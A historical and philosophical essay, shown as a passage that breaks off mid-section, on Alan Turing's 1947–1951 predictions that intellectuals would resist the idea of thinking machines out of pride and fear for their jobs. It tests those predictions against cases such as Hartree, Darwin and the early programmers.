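# Intellectuals' resistance to thinking machines, and Turing's prediction of it

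## What "thinking machine" means, and how people can resist one

Between 1947 and 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that educated people would resist the idea that a machine can think. He thought they would do so partly out of pride, because they believe the power of thought makes humans superior, and partly out of fear for their livelihoods, because they are paid to think.

A thinking machine is a machine that someone claims does what would count as thinking in a person. "Thinking machine" was the usual popular term before American researchers coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955. The term is vaguer than it sounds, and the writing teacher Ryan Leack reports in *Can AI think* that students have plenty of opinions on whether AI is intelligent but often look blank when he asks whether it thinks. Intellectuals, for the purpose of Turing's prediction, are people whose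 work and standing depend on thinking, such as scholars, scientists, writers and senior officials.

### The computer of the late 1940s

Before the 1940s a computer was usually a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, many thousands of these clerks worked in commerce, government and research, calculating by fixed methods. At the start of the Second World War the US Army's ballistics laboratory trained about a hundred of them, mostly women with college degrees, to work out firing tables for guns. According to Martin's *ENIAC* (1995), each pairing of gun and shell required two to four thousand trajectories, and one trajectory could take a person three days. So one of the first jobs electronic machines took over was done by educated people, though not people of much standing.

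Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained the digital computer by comparing it with a clerk who has a supply of paper and a book of rules that the clerk must follow. The machine's store replaces both the paper and the book. An executive unit carries out the single operations, and a control takes the instructions in the right order. Each instruction is a number. In Turing's example, 6809430217 means add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302, with the final 17 standing for the operation. Other instructions send the machine to a different place in the list if a certain position holds a zero, so it can repeat steps until a condition is met. Turing called the list an instruction table and called the work of writing one programming.

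A stored-program machine keeps its instructions in memory as numbers, alongside its data. ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1945, had no stored program, and its operators set it up for each new job with plugs and switches. The first working general-purpose electronic machine with a stored program was the Manchester "Baby", which ran its first program, of seventeen instructions, on 21 June 1948. This design matters to the argument about thinking for two reasons. Given enough storage and time, one machine could do any calculation that somebody could write a program for, so it had no fixed purpose that would show what it could not do. The machine could also change its own instructions, because they were numbers, and Turing had already proposed in 1947 that a machine could learn from experience this way. Turing put the storage capacity of the enlarged Manchester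 machine at about 165,000 binary digits, or some twenty kilobytes, which is tiny by later standards.

Newspapers called these machines brains. When the US War Department unveiled ENIAC in February 1946, the mathematician Arthur Burks had it add 5,000 numbers in one second. He then had it compute a shell's trajectory in twenty seconds, ten seconds less than the shell would have taken to land. One headline Martin collected was "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein".

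The historian of technology Aristotle Tympas found that people had called calculating devices brains for decades before the electronic computer, and had called even the slide rule "brainy", so reporters did not invent the comparison. Scientists encouraged it too. Time's *The Thinking Machine* reported the mathematician Norbert Wiener's belief that the brain resembles a computing machine, and the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch's stronger claim that the brain is one, with nerve cells as its relays. Turing dismissed one popular reason for the comparison, that brains and computers both run on electricity. Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer in the nineteenth century that would have used wheels instead, so Turing argued that electricity could not be essential to the comparison and that any important likeness would be in how the two functioned.

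*Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (Berkeley, 1949) made the fullest popular case for saying that machines think. Edmund Berkeley, an American consultant who had worked in Harvard's computing laboratory, defined thinking by behaviour because nobody could observe in detail how a living brain thinks. By his definition, a person is thinking when they add 12 and 8, read a signpost at a fork and pick a road, or find an address on a map. Machines of the 1940s could do the equivalent of each. "A machine, therefore, can think," he concluded. The conclusion follows if one accepts the definition, but the definition is very generous. As Berkeley himself pointed out, an ordinary office adding machine passes the first test. Anyone who finds that absurd will want thinking to include something more. Much of the later quarrel is about what else thinking requires, and whether people raise the requirement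 each time a machine meets it, a habit that later writers named the AI effect.

### Denial and refusal

One way to resist a thinking machine is denial, the claim that machines do not or cannot think. A man on holiday in Lisbon might use a translation program to read menus all week while insisting that it doesn't understand the words. Another way is refusal, the claim that people should not build or use such machines, whatever the machines can do. The man's sister might agree that the program translates well, probably better than she does, but not let her children use it for their French homework. Denial answers the first question in the title of Leack's article, "Can AI think – and should it?", and refusal answers something close to the second.

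John Mauchly, who invented ENIAC with J. Presper Eckert, is a clear case of denial without refusal. He told the *Baltimore Sun* in 1946 that the machine did not replace original human thinking and only freed scientists from drudgery. Later that year a pupil at a Mennonite school wrote to him about doing an algebra problem on a computer. Mauchly replied, in a letter that Martin quotes, that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic", and that faster machines would make the country need more trained mathematicians. He still went into business with Eckert to build computers for sale.

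The idea of opposing thinking machines while accepting that they are possible is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), the opponents of machinery fear machines because they expect them to develop minds and overtake humanity. They demand "an immediate stop to all further mechanical progress", which *Mocking AI Panic*, an article on Turing and the fear of machines, quotes as ridicule of such people. Butler was joking, but the position is coherent, and people have since held it seriously.

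The weak form of denial covers only existing machines and the strong form covers every possible machine, so they need different evidence. Mauchly's letter was about the machines of 1946, and he was right about them, even though later programs could do algebra. A person who holds that no machine could ever think has to rule out machines that nobody has built yet. Turing said explicitly that his question concerned "imaginable computers", not the ones then working, so a list of current machines' failures could not settle it.

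The two attitudes can also combine, and a signature on a petition doesn't show how. One teacher may object to a program that marks essays because it does not understand them, while another objects because it marks so well that schools will stop paying people to do it. Both refuse to use it and can campaign together, although their views of the program conflict. Turing also suspected that people who dread thinking machines persuade themselves that such machines are impossible.

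### Why intelligence carries rank

In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave argues that Western thinkers have used cleverness to decide who should rule. This might help explain why a machine that is cleverer than people upsets them more than one that is merely taller, such as a crane. Cave begins with Plato, who proposed that a philosopher should be king of the ideal state, a radical idea at a time when its rivals included democracy and hereditary monarchy. Plato's pupil Aristotle put the link between mind and power to a more conservative use. He held that some people are born to rule and others to obey, that reason marks out the rulers, and that a person without it is "a slave by nature". By that measure he placed those who work with their minds above those who work with their bodies, men above women, and humans above animals.

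The argument came back into favour in the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted a replacement for hereditary rule and European states wanted a justification for conquest. Colonisers claimed that the peoples they conquered were mentally inferior and so unfit to govern themselves. In the nineteenth century the English scientist Francis Galton set out to show that mental ability was inherited and decided who succeeded in life. American psychologists then turned a French test for identifying children who needed special teaching into a scale for ranking everybody, and used it to test 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War. One of those psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank races by intelligence, and later admitted that his analysis was baseless. In an earlier essay, *Intelligence*, Cave concludes that calling a person intelligent always also means judging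 "what they are permitted to do".

On this view, a machine that outthinks people looks like a rival ruler. Anyone who believes that the clever are entitled to command, and who has done well out of that belief, must either give way to the machine or give up the belief. Cave uses this to explain the researcher Kate Crawford's observation, which is an impression rather than a count, that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were those of affluent white men. He also argues that because intelligence has long been associated with the professional class, people assume an "intelligent" machine will take professional jobs, and so they worry about lawyers when poorer people are more likely to suffer. Turing's explanations from pride and from livelihood are therefore connected, since intellectuals owe both their rank and their income to intelligence.

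However, the link between intelligence and the right to rule has not been continuous in Western history. For most of the two thousand years after Aristotle, as Cave concedes, Europeans valued piety above intellect and justified kings by birth or by the will of God. A clever machine would not have threatened a king's claim to rule by birth. This makes it hard to treat the link as a fixed feature of Western thought that explains the fear of machines wherever it appears. The argument can still apply to societies that select people by examinations and tests, and so to the professors and civil servants of Turing's day.

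### Motive and truth

Explanations of this kind can lead people to commit the genetic fallacy, which is to treat the motive or origin of a belief as proof that the belief is false. Suppose a surgeon who would earn a large fee from an operation tells a patient that she needs it. The fee is a good reason to get a second opinion, but it isn't evidence that she is well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes a similar fallacy, in which people reject a factory owner's pollution studies simply because the results suit the owner, although the studies may be sound.

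Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, argues that a belief's origin is evidence that it is true if the source is reliable, such as good eyesight in daylight at a few feet. An unreliable source, though, is seldom evidence that a belief is false. Wishful thinking is unreliable, but that doesn't mean it usually gives the wrong answer. Klement compares it to a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is right about half the time. Learning that someone believes something because they want to may show that the belief is unjustified, but it leaves open whether the belief is true. Anyone who wants to refute the deniers by pointing to their pride would have to show that pride makes people wrong about machines more often than right, which is a much stronger claim than that pride influences them.

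It also matters whether the person offers an argument or only an opinion. If the surgeon just says "trust me", the fee weakens the advice, because the patient has only the surgeon's judgment to rely on. If the surgeon shows an X-ray, another doctor can read it without knowing who gets paid. Similarly, a famous scientist's self-interest would weaken a bare assurance that machines will never think, but not a proof that they can't, because others could check the proof.

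People other than the resisters also had a stake in whether machines were called brains, though their interests don't bear on whether ENIAC could think. Talk of brains helped to raise money. Martin describes the ENIAC press conference as partly a way to answer scientists who thought the machine a waste of money, and to win public funds for its successor. But the same talk soon threatened the sales of office machine makers. Jokes about electronic brains taking over clerks' desks were feeding a fear of unemployment, and the industry responded with a publicity campaign and testimony before Congress, according to a Penn State account of research on the period.

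Each case of resistance therefore raises two separate questions. One is about the objectors' motives, which means looking at what they stood to lose and whether their objections matched those losses. The other is whether their arguments hold, regardless of who makes them or why.

### Intellectuals who did not resist

Turing also predicted that the feeling would be stronger in intellectuals than in other people. Cases chosen because somebody resisted cannot test this, because they do not show how common resistance was in either group. The written record makes the problem worse, since professors who were not worried about computers had little reason to write to newspapers about them. Such cases can still show which arguments people used and whether the motives Turing named were plausibly at work.

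Resistance may have been the exception. Tympas holds that there was "not much objection" after the war to presenting the computer as a thinking machine, because the public had heard such language for decades. His evidence is mostly popular vocabulary, so it doesn't show what scholars thought of the idea, but it is a reason not to treat a few angry lectures as typical of the period.

Many of the people who built and defended the machines were intellectuals by any definition. Max Newman, who founded the Manchester computing laboratory, was a mathematician, as were Turing and John von Neumann, the Princeton professor whose writings made the stored program widely known. The wartime codebreaker Donald Michie later founded a university department of machine intelligence in Edinburgh. Berkeley, who had no doubt that machines could think, closed his book with a chapter on how society might control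 them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Strachey wrote the first working AI program as an amateur programmer while teaching at Harrow, and by the summer of 1952 it could play a complete game of draughts at a reasonable speed. All of these people lived by thinking and presumably took some pride in it, so people can have the motives Turing described without resisting the machines.

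## What Turing predicted about intellectuals, 1947 to 1951

Turing's remarks on why intellectuals would resist thinking machines amount to a few sentences each in a lecture, an official report, a philosophy paper and two radio talks. They do not all make the same prediction, and both the wording and the motive he named changed over the years.

### Masters and servants, 1947

On 20 February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer he was designing at the National Physical Laboratory, a government research institute. He expected it to do the work of about 10,000 human computers, so large calculations by hand would die out. But he thought that, at least at first, it would take "a great number of mathematicians of ability" to put problems into a form the machine could handle and to prove how large its errors might be, because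 a machine lacks the common sense that warns a clerk when a result looks wrong.

Turing divided the people who would work with the ACE into its masters and its servants. The masters would write its instruction tables, and the servants would act as its limbs, feeding it cards, repairing it and collecting its data. He expected the machine to take over both roles in time. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. For example, a curve-following device could do the work of the "girls" who read values off graphs and punched them on cards. The masters were also at risk, because as soon as a technique became "at all stereotyped", somebody could write an instruction table that let the machine do it alone.

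Earlier in the lecture, Turing had described how a technique gets into that state, using the example of interpolation, which means estimating a value between two entries in a printed table. A mathematician has to work out once how the machine should interpolate. After that, every program that needs the method can use the same instruction table, and the mathematician can forget how it works. Each time the masters do this, they make part of their own skill available to anyone.

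Turing thought the masters might refuse to go on mechanising their own work because they would be "unwilling to let their jobs be stolen from them". They would then surround that work with mystery and answer any dangerous suggestion, presumably a proposal to mechanise it, with excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish". He called this reaction "a very real danger".

In this first version the motive is livelihood, and Turing does not mention pride. He is talking about mathematicians who program, a much smaller group than intellectuals in general. He belonged to that group, and some of his audience probably did too. These mathematicians need not believe what they say. A master who calls his work too subtle for any machine, so that nobody will try to mechanise it, is refusing to let a machine do the job while pretending to think it can't.

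Turing mentioned no resistance from the servants. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, asks why people contest the automation of white-collar work while often treating the automation of blue-collar work as acceptable. Manual workers have objected too, as when English textile workers smashed knitting frames in the 1810s, so a lack of objection can't explain the difference. Turing's lecture suggests that the two groups differ in their power to resist. A young woman who punches cards cannot stop an engineer from building a curve follower, but the masters write the instruction tables, and a manager would ask them whether a task can be mechanised.

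### Rivals in intellectual power, 1948

In the summer of 1948 Turing wrote a report for the laboratory called "Intelligent Machinery", which was first published in 1968. He began by noting that people usually assume, without argument, that machines cannot show intelligent behaviour, and he listed five reasons for this attitude. One was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. Another was the religious belief that building such machines would be a "Promethean irreverence", after the Titan in Greek myth who stole fire from the gods. The other three were the very limited abilities of the machines people had known until about 1940, mathematical results about what machines cannot prove, and the view that any intelligence in a machine only reflects its maker's.

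Turing wrote that the unwillingness to admit rivals occurs "as much amongst intellectual people as amongst others: they have more to lose". But if intellectuals have more to lose, one would expect them to be more unwilling than others, rather than equally unwilling. Perhaps he assumed that his readers would expect educated people to be less prone to emotional prejudice, and meant that their larger stake cancelled this advantage. He did not explain, nor did he say what they would lose. Rank fits best, because the subject is rivals, though a job would fit too.

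Turing added that people who admitted the possibility all agreed it would be very disagreeable, rather like being overtaken by another species of animal. So he did not expect people to welcome thinking machines once they stopped denying that such machines were possible.

Turing called the first two objections "purely emotional" and said they did not really need refuting. He thought argument was unlikely to overcome them, though actually producing the machines "would probably have some effect". Until then, he admitted, anyone swayed by such feelings would feel rather uneasy about the whole project. He also thought the feelings could not be ignored altogether, since the idea of intelligence is itself "emotional rather than mathematical".

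He returned to that last thought at the end of the report, writing that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If two people watch the same machine, the one who has worked out the rules of its behaviour will be less inclined to call it intelligent. Gonçalves takes this to mean that Turing expected experts to explain machine intelligence away, a habit close to the AI effect. If so, Turing had a third explanation, besides pride and pay, for why learned people would resist.

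### Heads in the sand, 1950

Turing's best-known statement on the subject is in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", published in the philosophy journal *Mind*. He called one of the paper's nine objections to thinking machines "Heads in the Sand". According to this objection, "The consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they cannot think. Turing said that people seldom put it so openly but that it affects "most of us who think about it at all", which seems to include himself. He explained that we like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and that we would most like proof that they are necessarily superior, because then they could never lose their commanding position.

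Turing expected this feeling to be "quite strong in intellectual people", because they value thinking more than other people do and are more likely to base their belief in human superiority on it. He gives the full explanation based on pride here, but doesn't mention intellectuals' concern for their livelihoods.

Turing called the feeling "quite strong" in intellectuals, which in British English can mean anything from fairly to very strong. Most readers have naturally inferred that it is stronger in them than in other people, because both halves of his reason compare the two groups. But he never wrote "strongest", and he never withdrew his 1948 statement that the unwillingness is equally common in both groups. The two statements can both be true, since a feeling may be equally common in both groups and still be more intense in the intellectuals who have it.

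Just before this objection, Turing addressed a theological one, which holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul and that God has given souls to humans but not to animals or machines. He thought its popularity was "clearly connected" with the same feeling. This is plausible, because if only humans have souls and only souls think, no engineer can threaten human superiority. But Turing offered no evidence for the connection, and plenty of people believed in souls long before anyone proposed a thinking machine.

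Turing answered the theological objection in theological terms, arguing that it implied a limit on God's power. In his view, an almighty God could give a soul to an elephant if he also gave it a suitable brain, and could do the same for a machine. People who built such machines would be no more guilty of usurping God's power than people who have children. Turing thought the Heads in the Sand objection too insubstantial to need refutation. "Consolation would be more appropriate", he wrote, and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls, the belief that souls pass into other bodies after death. He was presumably joking that anyone distressed by the superiority of machines could hope to come back as one.

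Elsewhere in the paper, Turing made one explicit comparison between intellectuals and other people. People who say that a machine can never surprise us, he wrote, assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He believed that philosophers and mathematicians are "particularly subject" to this fallacy. He attributed ordinary denial that machines can think to poor induction from a small sample rather than to vanity. Someone who has seen thousands of machines, each ugly and useless outside one narrow purpose, will conclude that all machines must be like that.

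Turing did not expect the resistance to last. He predicted that by the end of the century "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

### Two radio talks, 1951

On 15 May 1951 the BBC broadcast a talk by Turing called "Can Digital Computers Think?". He began with ordinary listeners, who hear of the machine's amazing feats and either suppose it must be a sort of brain or disbelieve the reports. Most scientists, he said, were contemptuous of this "almost superstitious attitude". They knew how the machines worked, and they agreed with Ada Lovelace, who had written in the 1840s that Babbage's planned engine could originate nothing and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In this account the educated resist the idea more than the public does, but Turing gave them a respectable reason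 for it. He agreed with Lovelace about how people were using computers at the time, but not that this was the only way to use them.

Near the end he turned to what he called the irrational arguments. Many people, he said, were extremely opposed to a machine that thinks "simply because they do not like the idea". If a machine could think, it might think better than we do, and even if we could control it by switching it off at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He said pigs and rats might in theory overtake us too, but we have lived with them for so long that we no longer worry about it. The new danger was closer, and if it came at all it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which he called "remote but not astronomically remote" and a reasonable cause of anxiety. This is the pride explanation again, but applied to the whole species without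 singling out intellectuals.

Turing remarked that speakers on thinking machines usually comforted their audience by claiming that no machine could ever imitate some human trait, such as writing good English or being influenced by sex appeal, and he said he could not offer that comfort.

Turing gave the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, for a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. This time he asked his listeners to assume that thinking machines were possible, and considered what would happen if people set out to build them. He expected religious opposition, unless people had become much more tolerant since Galileo's day, and equally strong opposition from intellectuals who feared "being put out of a job". He was returning to the livelihood explanation after four years, and now applied it to intellectuals in general, or at least to those who were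 afraid. Because he assumed the machines were possible, the opposition he predicted was to building them, which this report calls refusal, whereas in 1948 and 1950 he had been explaining denial.

Turing thought the intellectuals were probably wrong to fear for their jobs, because there would be plenty to do in trying to keep one's intelligence up to the standard that the machines set. A handwritten clause on the typist's copy of the talk, marked as coming from Turing's own typescript, adds the task of trying to understand what the machines were trying to say. A 1996 printing of the talk omits the clause. This is weak reassurance, because a translator who spends her evenings studying a machine's translations has plenty to do but may not be paid for it. In 1947 Turing had said that the masters really were liable to lose their places. And in 1951, two sentences after the reassurance, he said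 that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'".

### Five claims to test

These texts contain five separate claims. A case of resistance can support one of them and count against another.

| Claim | Turing's version | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Who resists | Intellectuals as much as other people (1948); the feeling is "quite strong" in them (1950) | Intellectuals resist less than other people do |
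| Pride explanation | They rest human superiority on the power of thought (1950) | People who put human worth in something else resist just as much |
| Livelihood explanation | They fear for their jobs (1947, 1951) | People whose jobs are safe resist just as much |
| Mystery and excuses | Experts protect their work with "well chosen gibberish" (1947) | Experts give clear reasons that outsiders can check |
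| Remedy | Working machines "would probably have some effect" (1948) | Opinion does not move after the machines work |

Turing's 1948 statement requires only that intellectuals resist the idea of thinking machines about as much as other people do, but the reason he gave in 1950 implies that they resist it more.

Pride and fear for one's livelihood are hard to tell apart in a professor, who has both at stake. They are easier to distinguish in people who have only one at stake. A retired philosopher on a secure pension has no job to lose but may have a good deal of pride. A young copywriter may need to pay the rent without caring at all whether humans are the cleverest beings on the planet. The two motives should also produce different objections. Pride should lead mainly to denial that machines think, since a machine that doesn't really think is no rival. Someone worried about work has no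 particular reason to care whether the machine really thinks, as long as the employer is satisfied with what it produces.

This complicates the remedy. A machine that does the work well should make denial harder to keep up, as Turing expected, but it also gives people much better grounds for fearing for their jobs, so refusal may grow as denial declines. Almost any change would satisfy the phrase "some effect". The prediction about educated opinion at the end of the century is much bolder because it has a direction and a date.

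### The programmers' priesthood

The prediction in Turing's 1947 lecture was tested early among the programmers it described. In the early 1950s they still wrote most programs as long lists of elementary instructions. Some proposed "automatic programming", in which a person would write something close to ordinary algebra and a program would turn it into instructions for the machine. John Backus, who led the IBM team that completed one such system, Fortran, in 1957, later recalled that many programmers regarded themselves as a priesthood, guarding skills and mysteries too difficult for ordinary people. They welcomed simple aids that relieved them of clerical drudgery, but met more ambitious plans with hostility and derision because they thought it absurd that a mechanical process could do the inventive work of writing an efficient program.

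Backus's account very closely matches what Turing had said about masters and mystery. But Backus was on the other side of the quarrel, and he was recalling it some twenty years later, after his side had won. The programmers also had a reason that was not gibberish. Computer time was very expensive, and the early automatic systems produced programs that ran several times slower than those of a good programmer. Anyone could check this by timing the two programs, and the objection was correct for the systems then in use. The mistake was to conclude that no system could do better. Backus's team accepted efficiency as the test and built Fortran, which produced programs nearly as fast as hand-written code and spread quickly among IBM's customers. The remedy worked on these experts much as Turing had said it would.

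By 2026 the situation had almost reversed. AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, whose programmers had built the systems and used them every day. Some programmers refuse to use AI, but the profession as a whole did not unite to keep it out, although it had far more to fear than in 1955. Fortran made programmers more productive and created work for many more of them, whereas an AI system that turns a plain-English request into a finished program does much of the work of Turing's "masters".

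So a threat to people's work is not enough to make them resist. One likely reason is competition. A programmer who refuses a useful tool falls behind colleagues who use it, and the refusal protects nobody unless nearly everyone joins in. Another is how the machines acquire the skill. Turing's masters could withhold their techniques because a machine could take one over only after a master had written it down as an instruction table. A large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text, learns programming from code that programmers have already published, so it is too late for them to protect that knowledge by surrounding their work with mystery.

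### Was Turing joking?

Scholars disagree about how seriously to take Turing's predictions, especially those in his 1951 talks. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited a standard collection of Turing's papers, wrote of the prophecy that machines would take control: "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." He added that the images nevertheless show how deeply Turing understood what computers could become, at a time when the only ones in existence were tiny. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, quotes the first remark without the second and concludes that Copeland treats the prophecy as childish comedy, a harsher judgment than the whole passage supports.

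In *Mocking AI Panic*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot described Turing's attitude as "gentle mockery" of the fear of machines, though with "a serious edge". She thought he seemed almost to welcome a humbling lesson for the human race. Gonçalves thinks Turing was satirizing intellectuals in positions of power rather than the whole human race. When Turing spoke of gibberish in 1947, he was needling the director of his own laboratory, Charles Darwin, and the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had told the newspapers a few months earlier that the new machines would not replace thought. Gonçalves believes Turing hoped learning machines would turn such men into ordinary people and spread power more evenly through society.

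Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges also connected the gibberish remark with Darwin, and drily called it "not the most tactful policy". But Hodges did not settle on one reading of Turing. In the passages that Gonçalves collects from the 1983 biography, Hodges describes him as a radical like the poet Shelley, though muted by an English sense of humour, and elsewhere as having something of Frankenstein in him, with "the proud irresponsibility of pure science".

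Part of the disagreement concerns *Erewhon*. In Butler's novel, a learned professor persuades his country that machines are evolving and will one day rule over people, and after a civil war the Erewhonians destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. An intellectual thus leads the resistance, and he worries about humanity's rank and doesn't mention his salary. According to the Taipei Times (2023), Butler had first set out the idea some years earlier, in a pseudonymous essay called "Darwin Among the Machines", four years after *On the Origin of Species*. Turing's mother recalled that he was particularly fond of the novel, and she thought it had possibly set him thinking about how to build an intelligent machine. He listed its chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper.

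If Butler was ridiculing people who fear machines, Turing may have mentioned *Erewhon* to show that he was doing the same. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) takes this view, and treats the mention as a signal that the remark about pigs and rats was ironic, but the mention and the remark come from different talks. The article also reports that Turing called the danger "remote" but leaves out the rest of his phrase, "but not astronomically remote", an omission that changes the meaning considerably. Butler's target is also disputed. Gonçalves reads the chapters on machines as an attack on Darwin's theory of evolution. Butler asked why, if life arose from lifeless matter, machines should not come to life as well. He returned to the question in a later book, apparently in earnest. Someone who cites Butler might therefore be laughing at the idea that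 machines could overtake us, or taking it seriously.

Gonçalves argues persuasively that Turing had particular people in mind in 1947, and that his remarks on intellectuals are too persistent to be throwaway jokes. But his claims about Turing's hopes go further than the texts. Turing never says that thinking machines would share out power, and in the second radio talk the machines end up with all of it. Proudfoot's reading fits the talk of May 1951, where Turing says "we" face humbling "as a species", but it barely accounts for his remarks about the masters and their gibberish.

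Turing could joke about his colleagues and still be right about them. The 1948 report, which he wrote for his employer, has the fewest jokes on this point, and in it he listed the unwillingness to admit rivals alongside a theorem of mathematical logic. Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing, said that Turing intended the 1950 paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as propaganda, to persuade philosophers, mathematicians and scientists to take intelligent machines seriously. This also suggests that Turing was serious about intellectuals' resistance, and that he probably thought at least some of them could be persuaded. But a propagandist has an interest in making the other side's doubts look like wounded pride, so his account of their motives is not neutral.

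### Did he commit the genetic fallacy?

Turing says that people deny machine thinking because they are proud, calls their objection emotional and declines to refute it. This can look like a fallacy, and it would be one if he concluded from their pride that machines can think, but he does not.

Turing did not draw that conclusion. The Heads in the Sand objection, as he worded it, is only that it would be dreadful if machines could think, which is no reason to believe that they can't. Similarly, a man who says he can't have cancer because he couldn't bear it has given his doctor no medical argument to answer, and consolation may be what he needs. Turing answered the objections that did contain arguments with arguments of his own, whatever he thought of the motives behind them. In the clearest case, he answered the theological objection in theological terms, then separately explained its popularity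 by people's feelings.

Turing treated the objection from mathematical logic in a similar way in 1948. The objection is that any machine that never makes a mistake must leave some mathematical questions unanswered, while human mathematicians keep finding new methods. Turing replied that intelligence does not require freedom from mistakes. He told the story of the mathematician Gauss, who as a schoolboy had to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54. Gauss saw that the numbers rise in equal steps, multiplied their average by the number of terms and at once wrote down 483. If the teacher then set another long sum with one number slightly out of step, the same shortcut that made Gauss quick might lead him to a wrong answer, while a duller child who added the numbers one by one would get it right. This reply may not settle the objection, but it addresses the argument itself and does not depend on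 the motives of the people who raise it.

Turing had weaker support for his claims about his opponents' motives. In May 1951 he told listeners that many people opposed the idea of a thinking machine for no rational reason whatever, but he gave no evidence for this. His forecast about gibberish carries a greater risk, because it can be used to dismiss any objection. If a translator says that a machine cannot handle poetry, a believer in the forecast can call that an excuse, and the more reasons she gives, the more elaborate the excuse appears. Used this way, the forecast could never be proved wrong. A fair test would examine the reasons first, as somebody could have done in 1955 by timing two programs, and call them gibberish only if they turned out to be empty.

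Turing said almost nothing about whether thinking machines should be built. "The consequences would be too dreadful" does not show that machines cannot think, but it is a legitimate kind of argument against building them. People reject plans every day because of their likely consequences, without being accused of putting their heads in the sand. Turing could not easily have dismissed the premise, since in 1951 he told the public that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and at some stage take control. He offered one practical reason for going ahead anyway, at the end of the May talk, which was that trying to make a thinking machine would help us find out how we think ourselves.

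## The British argument over electronic brains, 1946 to 1952

The British public heard about Turing's ideas from an admiral before Turing had published anything on machine intelligence. On 31 October 1946 Viscount Mountbatten, a wartime commander and president of the British Institution of Radio Engineers, told its members that engineers could now develop an electronic brain. He said it would do work like that of the "semi-automatic portion of the human brain", taking in information about other machinery and providing "an intelligent – I repeat, intelligent – link" to whatever action was needed. He added that machines then being designed would exercise choice and judgment, and that one might even play a mediocre game of chess. Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, connects the chess example with a report Turing wrote for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in late 1945. The Times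 covered the speech the next day, and many foreign papers put it on their front pages.

### Hartree and Darwin object to the word "brain"

Douglas Hartree, the professor of mathematical physics at Cambridge, replied in a letter that The Times printed on 7 November under the heading "The 'Electronic Brain': A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought". He wrote that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". In a 1949 book he explained that he had objected to the term because laymen would take it to mean the equipment could think for itself, whereas the designer and the operator had to do all the thinking beforehand. By then he had found Ada Lovelace's similar remark about Babbage's engine, and he quoted it in support.

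Hartree was right about how people used the machines of 1946, and Turing agreed. But Turing had replied in his 1947 lecture that a machine could also learn from experience. Hartree then gave some ground and made only the weak form of denial, clearly enough for anyone to check. In a passage of the 1949 book that Gonçalves quotes in *Can machines think?*, he wrote that whether anyone could build equipment that learned was "a stimulating and exciting question", and that he had meant only the machines built or planned at the time.

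Hartree had no obvious reason to feel threatened by computers, which were good for his career. He was working with the team that built the EDSAC computer at Cambridge, and he had helped Max Newman get Royal Society money for the Manchester computing laboratory. Only one remark suggests that he had more than a technical objection. He told the Daily Telegraph that same week that the recent fashion for decrying human reason was "a path which leads straight to Nazism". He was defending the standing of human reason, which is close to what Turing meant by pride. But the remark isn't evidence about what machines can do, and eighteen months after the end of the war in Europe, he seems to have been thinking of politics rather than whether humans outrank machines.

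Turing told the same reporter that in perhaps thirty years people would be able to ask the machine a question as easily as they would ask another person. Two days later he was more careful with a local paper, the Surrey Comet. When its reporter suggested that chess needs judgment as well as memory, Turing agreed that this was a matter for philosophers, but thought experiment might settle it "in about 100 years time". According to Gonçalves, in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Hartree wanted computers for fast calculation in physics, logistics, energy and warfare, while Turing wanted them for work on biology and the mind.

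Charles Darwin, the director of the NPL and a grandson of the naturalist, wrote to The Times a week after Hartree. His position was awkward because the laboratory had briefed Mountbatten about Turing's machine and then asked him not to name it. Darwin confirmed that Mountbatten had described the machine's powers "correctly in every respect", but explained that engineers could hope to imitate only the large part of the brain that works automatically and unconsciously. Mountbatten had claimed only that machines would take over the semi-automatic part, at least to begin with, so the disagreement was smaller than the headlines suggested.

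In private, Darwin was less sure where the limit lay. In July 1947 he wrote a letter supporting a year's leave for Turing, who wanted to see how much of the work of the higher parts of the brain a machine could do, and whether it could learn by experience. Darwin thought this theoretical work would be "better done away from here". He had a computer to deliver, and his laboratory did not get even a small version of it running until May 1950, so he had good reason to promise little in public, whatever he thought of the human mind. His behaviour looks more like ordinary institutional caution than the gibberish Turing predicted experts would talk to protect their work, though Turing may have had him in mind.

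### Jefferson's Lister Oration

Geoffrey Jefferson, the professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, made a much fuller case on 9 June 1949 in a lecture called "The Mind of Mechanical Man". It was his Lister Oration, which accompanied a medal from the Royal College of Surgeons. He had read Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, published the previous autumn, and had asked the engineer F. C. Williams about the computer Williams was building at Manchester. Jefferson told his audience that doctors were "being pushed, gently not roughly pushed", into accepting a great likeness between electronic machines and the nervous system.

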